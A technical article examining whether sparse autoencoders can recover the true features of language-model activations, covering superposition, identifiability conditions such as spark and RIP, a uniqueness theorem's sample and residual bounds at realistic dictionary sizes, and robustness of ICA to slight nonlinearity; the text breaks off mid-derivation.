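# Linearity assumptions in dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders: why they are hard to verify and what happens when they are slightly wrong

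## What dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into interpretable parts. It belongs to dictionary learning, a family of statistical methods that describe each data point as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. These methods assume that the data arose this way, which for a language model means that its internal states are sparse sums of fixed directions. If that is true, there are theorems that give conditions under which enough data determine those directions. An SAE still returns a list of directions when the assumption is false, and the list may look just as convincing.

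### Activations, features and the model

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every word or word fragment. This vector, the activation $x$, has $d$ entries, often several thousand. A feature is a variable that the network is thought to represent, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers can't observe features directly, so the existence of any given one is a hypothesis.

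Many neurons, the single entries of the activation, respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron often can't be read as one feature. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

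Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that sparse coding of natural images can explain the response patterns of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues applied the same idea to artificial networks, using toy models whose input features they had chosen. In those models, the hidden vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, and when the features are sparse, the trained models represent more features than the hidden layer has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). From 2023 on, several groups trained SAEs on real language models, for which no list of true features exists to check the results against.

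The model behind all of this work is

$$x = Dz + b + r.$$

The dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, usually with $m$ much larger than $d$. Each column, called an atom, is a unit vector representing a direction. The sparse code $z$ lists how much of each atom goes into this activation. At most $k$ of its $m$ entries are nonzero, and the atoms with nonzero entries form its support. The bias $b$ is a constant offset, and the residual $r$ is whatever remains. Without a limit on $r$, the equation could hold for any activation and any choice of $D$, $z$ and $b$, because $r$ could make up the difference. The model therefore includes a bound, $\|r\| \le \varepsilon$, and the strength of its claim depends largely on how small $\varepsilon$ is.

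### How the autoencoder works

Classical dictionary learning searches for $D$ and all the codes together, minimising the total squared residual with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients per code. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that this problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time). Practical algorithms approximate the solution, typically running a new search for each data point's code.

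An SAE replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder, and the right-hand one is the decoder. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the coefficients are never negative. A hidden unit, together with its coefficient and its atom, is called a latent.

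In the ReLU version, training adjusts $W$, $c$, $D$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The sum on the right is the L1 penalty. It replaces a count of the nonzero coefficients, which gradient descent can't minimise because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The atoms must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every atom to compensate. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes coefficients too small. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times one atom, with no bias. Minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a$ above $\lambda/2$), so the autoencoder leaves a residual of length $\lambda/2$ even when the data fit the model perfectly and it has learned the correct atom.

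The TopK version drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero, and minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ alone. This removes the shrinkage, but the researcher has to choose $k$ before training, and the same $k$ applies to every activation, however many features are active on it.

### Three meanings of "linear"

People who call a network's representations linear may mean any of three things. The first is additivity, meaning that when several features are active, the activation $x$ is the sum of their individual contributions, apart from the bias. The second is that each feature has one fixed direction, and its strength changes only the length of its contribution along that direction. The third is linear readout, meaning that each feature has a probe vector $v_i$ whose dot product with $x$ gives the feature's value, up to a small error.

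Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that the 2022 definition had conflated additivity with one-dimensionality. His revised definition keeps two properties, composition as addition and intensity as scaling, and allows a feature to occupy several dimensions. A feature arranged on a circle can meet this definition because each point on the circle lies on a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes the intensity without changing the meaning. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that a failure of additivity would send the field "back to the drawing board". An ordinary SAE, however, gives each latent a single atom, so it needs several latents to cover a circle.

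Linear readout is separate from linear representation. Elhage and colleagues had treated the first as a consequence of the second, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguished them. In its small example, a "happy" feature lies along $(1, 0)$ and a "cat" feature lies 60 degrees away, along $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. Reading along the cat direction also picks up half of any happiness present, while the probe $(0, 2/\sqrt{3})$ gives the cat value exactly and is unaffected by happiness. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction in which the network writes it, which is a good reason for an SAE to have separate encoder and decoder weights.

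Two features in two dimensions leave room for exact probes. With more features than dimensions the probe for feature $i$ returns

$$v_i \cdot x = z_i\,(v_i\cdot d_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(v_i\cdot d_j),$$

and the sum on the right is interference. Up to $k$ terms can pile up in the same direction, so to keep the total below a tolerance each overlap must be roughly that tolerance divided by $k$. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every $k$-sparse code this way takes a layer whose width grows nearly as $k^2$. A sparse search, by contrast, can recover the codes exactly at a width of order $k\log(m/k)$. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely helps. That matters here because a bias and an activation function are all that an SAE encoder adds to a linear map.

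The $k^2$ result covers the worst case, and the average case can be much better. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-off features stored in a single dimension as $x = z_1 - z_2$, each active independently with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder is right unless both are active, and it explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best purely linear decoder explains 50% however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing.

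Linear readability does not imply additivity either, so successful linear probes do not establish it. In the three-dimensional activation $x = (z_1, z_2, z_1 z_2)$, the first two coordinates give both features exactly, but the activation is not a sum of two fixed directions because the third coordinate is nonzero only when the features occur together. An SAE needs additivity and fixed directions because its decoder can only produce sums of fixed directions, and its encoder needs something close to linear readout.

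### Three lines in a plane

Linearity in all these senses would still not be enough to find the atoms. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with atoms 120 degrees apart, and that $b$ and $r$ are zero and the coefficients can take either sign. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines through the origin. Somebody who sees only the activations can then recover the atoms, up to order and sign, because a dictionary of three atoms that rebuilds each point from a single atom must have one atom along each line.

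When two features are active at a time, the activations spread over the whole plane. The true atoms rebuild each point exactly with two coefficients, but so does any other pair of independent directions, such as the horizontal and vertical axes. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs three directions to cover the plane, and any three that surround the origin will do. The residual and the number of active atoms cannot distinguish the true atoms from these alternatives, though extra knowledge of how the coefficients are distributed might.

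The activations are sums of fixed directions in both cases. Sparsity identified the atoms when $k = 1$, but no longer did when one more feature was active.

### Conditions on the dictionary, the data and the encoder

To generalize this example, define the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, some set of at most $2k$ atoms must be dependent. The spark condition requires the spark to be greater than $2k$, which rules this out, so each activation has at most one $k$-sparse code. Any two of the three atoms in the plane are independent, but all three together are dependent, so their spark is 3. The condition therefore holds for $k = 1$ but fails for $k = 2$.

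Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, so researchers often use coherence instead. Coherence, $\mu$, is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms, which is easy to compute. If $\mu(2k-1) < 1$, the spark condition holds. (Wang and colleagues give the looser condition $\mu(k-1) < 1$, but the three atoms in the plane, with $\mu = 1/2$, satisfy it at $k = 2$, where the codes are not unique.) The test is crude because it depends only on pairs of atoms, and a dictionary that fails it may still have a high spark. Coherence also cannot fall much below $1/\sqrt{d}$ once atoms far outnumber dimensions, so the test can certify uniqueness only up to a $k$ of about $\sqrt{d}/2$.

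Neither measure describes how a dictionary behaves under error as well as the restricted isometry property (RIP) does. A dictionary has this property if, for some $\delta < 1$ and every code with at most $2k$ nonzero entries,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

RIP implies the spark condition and also limits how much two codes for the same activation can differ when there is a residual. If two $k$-sparse codes each rebuild the activation to within $\varepsilon$, then $D(z - z')$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, so the codes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. The spark condition gives no such limit, because a dictionary can satisfy it while some of its atoms are so nearly dependent that two very different codes rebuild the same activation with only a tiny residual.

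All of this concerns finding codes when the dictionary is already known. Learning the dictionary also requires varied supports, meaning that features must appear in enough different combinations. If two features are always active together, the data determine the plane their atoms span but not the atoms themselves. Wang and colleagues omit this condition from their recovery theorem, which is based on spark. The theorem fails without it, because if the same $k$ features are active on every input, other sets of $k$ directions in the same subspace fit equally well. This may be a problem for real text, since many plausible features, such as Python code and indentation, rarely occur apart.

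The residual has to be small relative to the activations. In the three-lines picture, an atom turned by an angle $\theta$ misses a point at distance $\ell$ from the origin by $\ell\sin\theta$. If each point may be missed by up to $\varepsilon$, each atom's direction is uncertain by about $\varepsilon/\ell_{\max}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest activation on its line. What the residual contains also matters. Random noise tends to average out over many samples, but the error from a missing feature, or from a part of the activation that depends nonlinearly on the features, is systematic, and more data will not remove it.

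Finally, the encoder must be able to find the right code. Because of the gap between $k\log(m/k)$ and $k^2$, a layer can be wide enough for a sparse search to recover every $k$-sparse code but too narrow for any encoder of the SAE's form to do so. In such a layer, the encoder will give some combinations of features the wrong code, even with a perfect dictionary. Training fits the atoms to the codes the encoder produces, so these errors can also shift the atoms.

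### Two kinds of identifiability

These assumptions are meant to ensure structural identifiability, meaning that the data determine the true dictionary and codes up to the order, sign and scale of the atoms. Any other dictionary that fits the same activations under the same constraints would then differ from the true one only in those three ways. Shi and colleagues place structural identifiability third on a six-level scale of claims about features, one level above decoding a feature's value, and point out that decoding can succeed where identification fails.

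Training has run-to-run stability, which some authors call statistical identifiability, when independent runs on the same data with different random seeds give nearly the same dictionary and codes. The usual measure pairs the atoms of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.

Two clearly different dictionaries cannot both be the true one, so if SAE training reliably recovers the true dictionary, repeated runs must agree. If they disagree, either the data do not determine the dictionary or training fails to reach the best solution. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a method with a strong enough built-in preference repeats the same errors on every run. For example, principal component analysis, which describes data by perpendicular axes of greatest variance, normally returns the same axes every time, even when the true atoms are nowhere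 near perpendicular.

With artificial data, researchers can measure both how well SAEs from different runs agree with one another and how well they match the true atoms. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 activations in 80 dimensions from 100 known atoms, five active at a time, and trained each type of SAE from ten random seeds. Standard TopK SAEs scored 0.572 on agreement between runs and 0.479 on agreement with the true atoms. A Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups of latents scored lower on the first measure (0.538) but slightly higher on the second (0.502). The margins are small, but choosing the more stable method would have meant choosing the less accurate one. On a language model, researchers can measure only the agreement between runs.

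### Why a good fit is weak evidence

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from a few atoms even if the activations don't consist of those atoms. A dictionary with one atom per data point reconstructs any finite data set perfectly with a single active atom each time, even if the data are random. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, credits this observation to Leo Gao of OpenAI and takes it as a warning against ever larger dictionaries.

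Testing an SAE on new data can reveal pure memorisation, but not subtler errors. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A wide SAE could learn nine atoms, one for each combination, instead of the six true ones. It would reconstruct new examples perfectly and have a lower training loss than an SAE with the true atoms. If the six true atoms are perpendicular and each active coefficient in the true code is 1, the true code has two active atoms and an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$, while the composite code has one active atom and a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$.

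Scores other than reconstruction can mislead in a similar way. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. On several common evaluations, these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes a weak and a strong hypothesis about how much of the network the model has to cover. The weak hypothesis is that networks use atoms to represent some or many of the features they use, and the strong one is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He treats both as separate from the claim that each atom means something simple to a person, since a network might use an atom for a loop counter that makes sense only within its own computation.

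Smith called the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one much more speculative. The many clear examples of linear features provide little evidence for the strong hypothesis, because researchers found them with tools that look for linear features. SAEs can be useful even if only the weak hypothesis is true. The recovery theorems, however, require the whole activation to be a sparse sum, up to a small residual. If only part of the activation is a sparse sum, an SAE may well find the features in that part, but the theorems do not guarantee that it will.

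In later comments, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong". He also noted that stronger versions of the hypothesis do seem to predict that a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on one set of ground-truth features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

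## A uniqueness theorem applied to a dictionary of realistic size

For a known dictionary, the spark condition guarantees that each activation has only one sparse code. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that under the same condition the activations also determine the dictionary, given enough of them with varied enough supports. Their theorem covers only activations that are exactly sparse sums. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended it to activations with a residual, proving that the error in the atoms is at most a constant times the residual if the residual is small enough. If we put the dimensions of a real SAE into their formula for the constant, very little of the guarantee is left, although some of the loss comes from the method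 of proof.

### What the theorem states

Suppose that every activation, after the bias is subtracted, is exactly $Dz_i$, where $D$ has $m$ unit-norm atoms and each $z_i$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Suppose also that another dictionary $\hat D$, with $\hat m$ atoms, can reconstruct each of these activations to within $\varepsilon$ using $k$-sparse codes. The theorem limits how far $\hat D$ can be from $D$.

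The theorem requires the data to include a family of supports, each with $k$ atoms. Every atom must belong to the same number $q$ of these supports, and the $q$ supports that contain a given atom must have no other atom in common. No family can meet this requirement if, for example, the atom for Python code is never active without the atom for indentation. One family that works places the atoms in a circle and takes every run of $k$ neighbours, so that $q = k$. On each support in the family, the data must contain more than $(k-1)\binom{\hat m}{k}$ activations, any $k$ of them linearly independent.

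The atoms in any two supports of the family must also be linearly independent together. The spark condition implies this but is stricter. For example, take five perpendicular atoms and a sixth that points along the sum of the first, third and fifth. The first, third, fifth and sixth atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails at $k = 2$. But if the features occur only in neighbouring pairs around a circle of six, no two pairs contain all four of these atoms, and the theorem still applies.

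When $\hat m = m$, the conclusion is that each true atom $d_j$ has its own partner in $\hat D$, and that a suitable scaling $c_j$ brings the two close together:

$$\|d_j - c_j\hat d_{\pi(j)}\| \le C_1\varepsilon, \qquad \text{provided that} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{2}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing and $\mu$ is the coherence of $D$. If $D$ satisfies the spark condition as well, the codes are also right to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$, under a stricter threshold that depends on how close any $2k$ atoms come to being dependent. For unit atoms the constant is

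$$C_1 = \frac{q+1}{(1-\xi)\,\ell}.$$

$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when the subspaces for different supports meet at shallow angles. $\ell$ measures how close the activations on one support are to being linearly dependent. Each set of $k$ activations that share a support in the family forms the columns of a matrix, and $\ell$ is the smallest singular value among all these matrices, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. A matrix's smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales a vector's length.

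The theorem assumes nothing about the alternative dictionary $\hat D$ except its size. This dictionary may violate the spark condition, and its codes may come from an SAE encoder, an exhaustive search or any other method.

Even the true model leaves a residual on real activations. If the true model and the alternative each leave a residual of at most $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$, so $2\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ throughout. Nonlinearity can be treated as a residual too. Suppose that $x = Dz + \eta\,g(z)$, where $g$ is any function whose length never exceeds $G$. The nonlinear part is then a residual of at most $\eta G$, and the theorem recovers the atoms to within $2C_1\eta G$ if $2\eta G$ is below the threshold. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the residual, so the guarantee still holds for slightly nonlinear activations, though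 how much nonlinearity it tolerates depends on $C_1$.

### How the proof works

The activations on any one support $S$ in the family lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, the span of its atoms. The alternative dictionary has $\binom{\hat m}{k}$ possible supports, and the data contain more than $(k-1)\binom{\hat m}{k}$ activations on $S$. By the pigeonhole principle, at least $k$ of these activations must share a support in the alternative codes. These $k$ activations are independent, so they span the whole subspace of $S$, and each lies within $\varepsilon$ of the subspace that the shared support spans. The two subspaces must therefore nearly coincide. If the $k$ activations are almost dependent, small errors can tilt the subspace they determine by a large angle, which is why $\ell$ appears in the constant.

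Intersections then identify the individual atoms. With $k = 2$, activations that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those that combine atoms 2 and 3 lie in another, and the planes meet in the line along atom 2. Each plane nearly coincides with a plane from the alternative dictionary, so the alternative planes meet in nearly the same line, and a counting argument shows that exactly one alternative atom lies along that line. When two planes meet at a shallow angle, a slight tilt of either one moves their intersection a lot, which the factor $1/(1-\xi)$ accounts for.

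If $\varepsilon = 0$, the subspaces coincide exactly and no angles are needed. Hillar and Sommer's earlier proof has this form.

### When two atoms can merge

If only one feature is active at a time, always with coefficient 1, a single activation per atom is enough. Garfinkle and Hillar show that $C_1 = 1$ in this case, so the guarantee holds for any $\varepsilon$ below $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/2}$.

This threshold is exactly where the guarantee has to stop. Take two unit atoms $a$ and $b$ with cosine $\mu$, and replace both with a single atom along $a+b$. The closest point to $a$ on that line is the midpoint $(a+b)/2$, at a distance of

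$$\frac{\|a-b\|}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{2}},$$

and the same point is equally far from $b$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches this value, a dictionary that has merged the two features fits within the tolerance, and nothing in the residual bound rules it out.

The general formula for $C_1$ is much looser. With $k = 1$ and coefficients of 1, it gives $2/(1-\mu)$, but the true value is 1.

| Cosine between the atoms | Residual at which they can merge | Threshold from the general formula |
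|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.011 |

The formula therefore understates the tolerance even in the simplest case, and by a factor of 20 for atoms with cosine 0.9.

Merging is still possible when more features are active. If both coefficients lie between 0 and $c$, the merged atom approximates their combined contribution with an error of at most $c\sqrt{(1-\mu)/2}$, and the error is zero when the coefficients are equal. The residual needed to merge two features is therefore proportional to their strength, so weak features become indistinguishable first as the allowed residual grows.

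### 4,096 atoms with 40 active

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$ on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A dictionary of this size is modest by today's standards.

Garfinkle and Hillar give a sufficient sample size of

$$m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m,$$

which uses the circular family of supports. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active it comes to about $5\times10^{101}$ activations. (Hillar and Sommer's bound for their main theorem, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$, comes to $4\times10^{194}$, so this is a large improvement.) Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. Almost all of the requirement comes from the pigeonhole step, which needs more activations on each support than there are ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096.

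The theorem also needs a nearly correct guess of the number of atoms. If $\hat D$ has $s$ more atoms than $D$, the theorem guarantees recovery of only

$$m - (q-1)s$$

true atoms. With the circular family, $q = 40$ and each surplus atom costs 39 guaranteed ones. One surplus atom leaves 4,057, a surplus of 105 leaves a single atom, and any larger surplus leaves none. So a dictionary that is 3% too large has no guarantee at all, and nobody knows the right size for a language model to anything like that precision.

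The theorem tolerates many more surplus atoms if the supports are the rows and columns of a square grid of atoms. Every atom then belongs to two supports, and each surplus atom reduces the number of guaranteed atoms by only one, so some guarantee remains until $\hat D$ is twice the size of $D$. But the grid requires $k = \sqrt m$, which for 4,096 atoms is 64 instead of 40, and the required sample grows to about $6\times10^{145}$. The data also have to contain those supports, and a researcher can't choose which features occur together in text.

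The guarantee also requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a threshold that depends on $C_1$. Garfinkle and Hillar do not evaluate $C_1$ at this size, but their formula implies a lower bound. The circular family requires about $10^{98}$ activations on each support, all in the same 40-dimensional subspace. If no activation is longer than 1, at least two must be within about 0.007 of each other. Any set of 40 activations that includes both is almost linearly dependent, so $\ell$ is below 0.0008. $C_1$ is therefore at least 50,000, and the threshold on the residual is at most about $1.4\times10^{-5}$.

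Meeting the sample requirement tends to lower the tolerance. The pigeonhole step needs many activations, but having more of them makes it more likely that some set of 40 is nearly linearly dependent. The proof must allow for the worst such set because it does not determine which activations will share a support in the alternative codes.

### The residual of a real autoencoder

The standard TopK SAE in the same experiments had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1. The residual's typical length is the square root of 0.166, or about 0.41, roughly 30,000 times the limit just calculated.

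A better proof might raise the limit a great deal, but not past the point where features can merge. Suppose the 40 active atoms are roughly perpendicular, their coefficients are about equal, and there is no bias. A reconstruction of length 1 then needs coefficients of about $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16. Two perpendicular features that never exceed this strength can merge once the residual reaches 0.11. At a residual of 0.41, an alternative dictionary could leave out six of the 40 active features on every input and still be within the tolerance.

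These figures are rough. The 0.41 is a root mean square, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the largest residual, which is at least as large. The atoms are not exactly perpendicular, and a nonzero bias would account for some of the activation's length. Allowing for the 16.6% of squared length that the SAE fails to reconstruct lowers the typical coefficient to 0.14. The assumption of equal coefficients probably matters most, since some features will be much stronger than average. But a residual of 0.41 would rule out merging two perpendicular features of equal strength only if their coefficients reached about 0.58, and each feature would then supply a third of the activation's squared length.

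The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which the residual of 0.41 points in the most damaging direction. If the residual were random noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, its component along any given atom would typically be $0.41/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.015, a tenth of a typical coefficient. Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that the effective noise in high dimensions may be much smaller than the worst case. But systematic errors from missing features and nonlinearity may not spread evenly, so users of an SAE can't assume that this component is as small as 0.015.

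### Why nobody can simply check the conditions

The theorem's conditions concern the true dictionary and the true codes, which are unknown for a language model. A researcher can instead substitute the learned dictionary and its codes for $D$ and $z_i$. If they satisfy the conditions, every other dictionary that rebuilds the same sparse sums to within $\varepsilon$ must be close to the learned one. This includes the true dictionary if the activations are sums of at most $m$ of its atoms, up to a small enough residual. Garfinkle and Hillar note that this procedure can confirm that a solution is unique, but that it is not efficient in general.

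Checking the spark condition directly means testing every set of 80 atoms for dependence, and 4,096 atoms have about $6\times10^{169}$ such sets. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proves that computing the spark is NP-hard. The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a given number of points that are all linked to one another. Each link becomes a column of a matrix, which is built to have a dependent set of columns of a particular size exactly when the network contains such a clique. A fast method for computing the spark would therefore solve the clique problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The paper also proves that certifying RIP with a given $\delta$ is NP-hard.

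These results are about the hardest cases, so the spark condition may still be easy to check for a particular dictionary. One small dependent set is enough to refute the condition, but even a long search that finds none doesn't prove that it holds.

The coherence test takes little compute, but with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions $\mu$ is at least 0.033, so the test can certify the spark condition only up to $k = 15$. Nelson and colleagues instead measure a weaker form of RIP on the supports that their SAE uses. This is practical, but it cannot replace the original condition.

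The theorem's own condition is easier to test than the spark condition because it involves only pairs of supports from the family. The circular family has about eight million pairs, and each takes one small matrix calculation. The constant is harder to compute. Computing $\xi$ for this family involves every collection of 41 supports, about $3\times10^{98}$ of them. The grid, with two supports per atom, has only 341,376 collections. But $\ell$ still requires a search over all sets of $k$ activations on each support, and Garfinkle and Hillar know of no efficient way to do this in general. A researcher who has all the parameters of a trained SAE may therefore still be unable to calculate how large a residual the theorem would tolerate.

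### Why recovery may work anyway

All of these conditions are sufficient, but Garfinkle and Hillar leave open which are necessary, so an SAE that fails to meet them may still have found the right atoms.

The spark condition is probably the smallest concern. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every dictionary satisfies it when $d \ge 2k$, and here $d = 768$ and $2k = 80$. They write the condition as a polynomial in the dictionary's entries that must not equal zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so a dictionary with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfies the condition with probability one. But a trained dictionary is not drawn at random. The argument also doesn't show how far the atoms are from being dependent, and that distance determines the tolerance for error.

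Recovery also seems to need far fewer samples than the theorem requires. The pigeonhole principle has to cover the worst assignment of activations to supports, but a typical assignment puts $k$ activations on a common support with far fewer samples. In simulations with small families of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success quickly approached one after the sample passed a small fraction of the stated size. However, a small fraction of $10^{101}$ could still be too many samples to collect, and simulations with small families do not show how the fraction changes as dictionaries grow.

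Experiments on images also suggest this. Hillar and Sommer used a random matrix to compress patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers. A dictionary trained on the compressed data looked like noise. But when they correlated its sparse codes with the original patches, they recovered the localised striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Compression had preserved the codes, as the theorem would predict for exactly sparse data, even with far fewer samples than the theorem prescribes. Nobody knows the true features of natural images, so the experiment can show that the two ways of learning agree but not that either is right.

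### Guarantees for the dictionary that training prefers

A more basic objection to the calculation with merged atoms is that it counts every dictionary that fits within the tolerance as equally good, while training optimizes for the best fit. A merged dictionary is therefore not a problem if the true one has a lower loss.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied the loss directly, using squared error with an L1 penalty. In their model every set of $k$ atoms is equally likely to be the support, the active coefficients are uncorrelated and never fall below some minimum size, and the noise is bounded. They proved that with high probability the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. Without noise, a sample of order $dm^3$ is enough. For 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms that is about $5\times10^{13}$, ignoring constant factors. This is 100,000 times the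 number of tokens Nelson and colleagues used, but 88 orders of magnitude smaller than Garfinkle and Hillar's figure.

The other conditions are no easier to satisfy. Gribonval and colleagues require that each atom's absolute dot products with any $k$ other atoms sum to at most 1/4. In any dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some atom has absolute dot products with 40 others that sum to at least 1.3, so no such dictionary can meet the requirement for $k$ above 7. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limits come partly from their use of coherence, and suggest that a proof based on RIP might allow much larger $k$, but they leave this to future work.

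The noise must be small compared with the weakest coefficient. In the easiest case, where the atoms are perpendicular and there are no more atoms than dimensions, the residual must stay below a quarter of that coefficient. If the weakest coefficient were as large as 0.16, the limit would be 0.04, and the SAE's residual is ten times that.

The theorem allows for outliers, data points that have nothing to do with the dictionary. This doesn't cover a network that represents only some of its features linearly, because an outlier is a whole activation, and such a network would have a nonlinear part in many or all of its activations. With 4,096 atoms, its general bound also limits the total squared length of the outliers to at most about 1/700,000 of the total squared length of the other data.

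Even if there is a local minimum near the true dictionary, training may not find it, and another dictionary may have a lower loss. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hiding Data Helps* that with noise and enough surplus atoms, some wrong dictionary fits better than the true one. They assume a true dictionary that satisfies RIP, add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, and minimise the squared error over all $k$-sparse codes. Their result holds even with unlimited data and an exact search for the best codes.

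The wrong dictionary in their proof has atoms that approximate combinations of two true atoms, much like the composite coloured shapes in Smith's example, so $k$ of them can reproduce any sum of $2k$ true atoms. The signal needs only $k$ true atoms, which leaves the other $k$ to fit the noise. Making the signal stronger does not remove the wrong dictionary's advantage, because that advantage comes entirely from fitting the noise.

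The proof shows that the true dictionary need not have the lowest loss, but for codes of bounded length its construction needs on the order of $m^2d$ atoms. With 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions, that is about 13 billion, again ignoring constants, so the proof does not show that SAEs of ordinary width are affected. Chidambaram and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Sulam and colleagues that a modest surplus of atoms can improve recovery when there is no noise. This suggests that the loss of 39 guaranteed atoms for each surplus atom overstates the danger.

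Chidambaram and colleagues propose masking, which computes each sparse code from some of the coordinates and measures the error on the rest. Noise is independent across coordinates, so fitting it in the visible ones doesn't reduce the error on the hidden ones. They prove that under certain conditions the true dictionary becomes optimal for this loss as the signal grows. In all of their experiments, masking recovered the true atoms better than the standard loss did, by a margin that grew with the number of surplus atoms. Masking may not work for a nonlinear residual, however. The nonlinear part of an activation depends on which features are active, so its visible coordinates can help predict its hidden ones, and a dictionary that fits it could still achieve a low masked loss.

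## What happens to recovery when the mixing is slightly nonlinear

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem treats slight nonlinearity as part of the residual, but for a dictionary of realistic size, the residual it allows is too small for the theorem to be useful. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) studied slight nonlinearity in independent component analysis (ICA), a simpler relative of dictionary learning, and worked out how far each recovered direction moves. When the mixing is close to linear, the error shrinks smoothly to zero as the nonlinearity does. But for some richer classes of mixing, a guarantee that holds when its assumptions are met exactly can fail when they are violated by an amount too small to detect.

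### Independent component analysis

ICA assumes that the data are linear mixtures $x = As$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of $s$, called sources, are statistically independent. It uses this independence to recover both $A$ and $s$ from $x$ alone, much as dictionary learning uses sparsity. We assume that each source has mean 0. We can also take each to have variance 1, because rescaling a source can be offset by rescaling its column of $A$.

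Independence isn't enough to recover the sources if they are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a circular cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and the rotated coordinates are also independent Gaussians. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that if the sources are non-Gaussian, the data determine them up to order, sign and scale.

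Most ICA algorithms start by whitening the data, a linear transformation that gives every direction variance 1. The sources then lie along perpendicular directions, so the algorithm only has to find a rotation. It applies a contrast function $G$, such as the fourth power, to the data's coordinate along each candidate direction, averages the result over the data, and looks for directions where this average is a local maximum or minimum.

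To see why this finds the sources, tilt the direction slightly, so that it picks up a small amount $\varepsilon$ of another source besides the source $s_1$. The average of $G$ then changes by about

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\varepsilon^2, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[s_1 g(s_1) - g'(s_1)],$$

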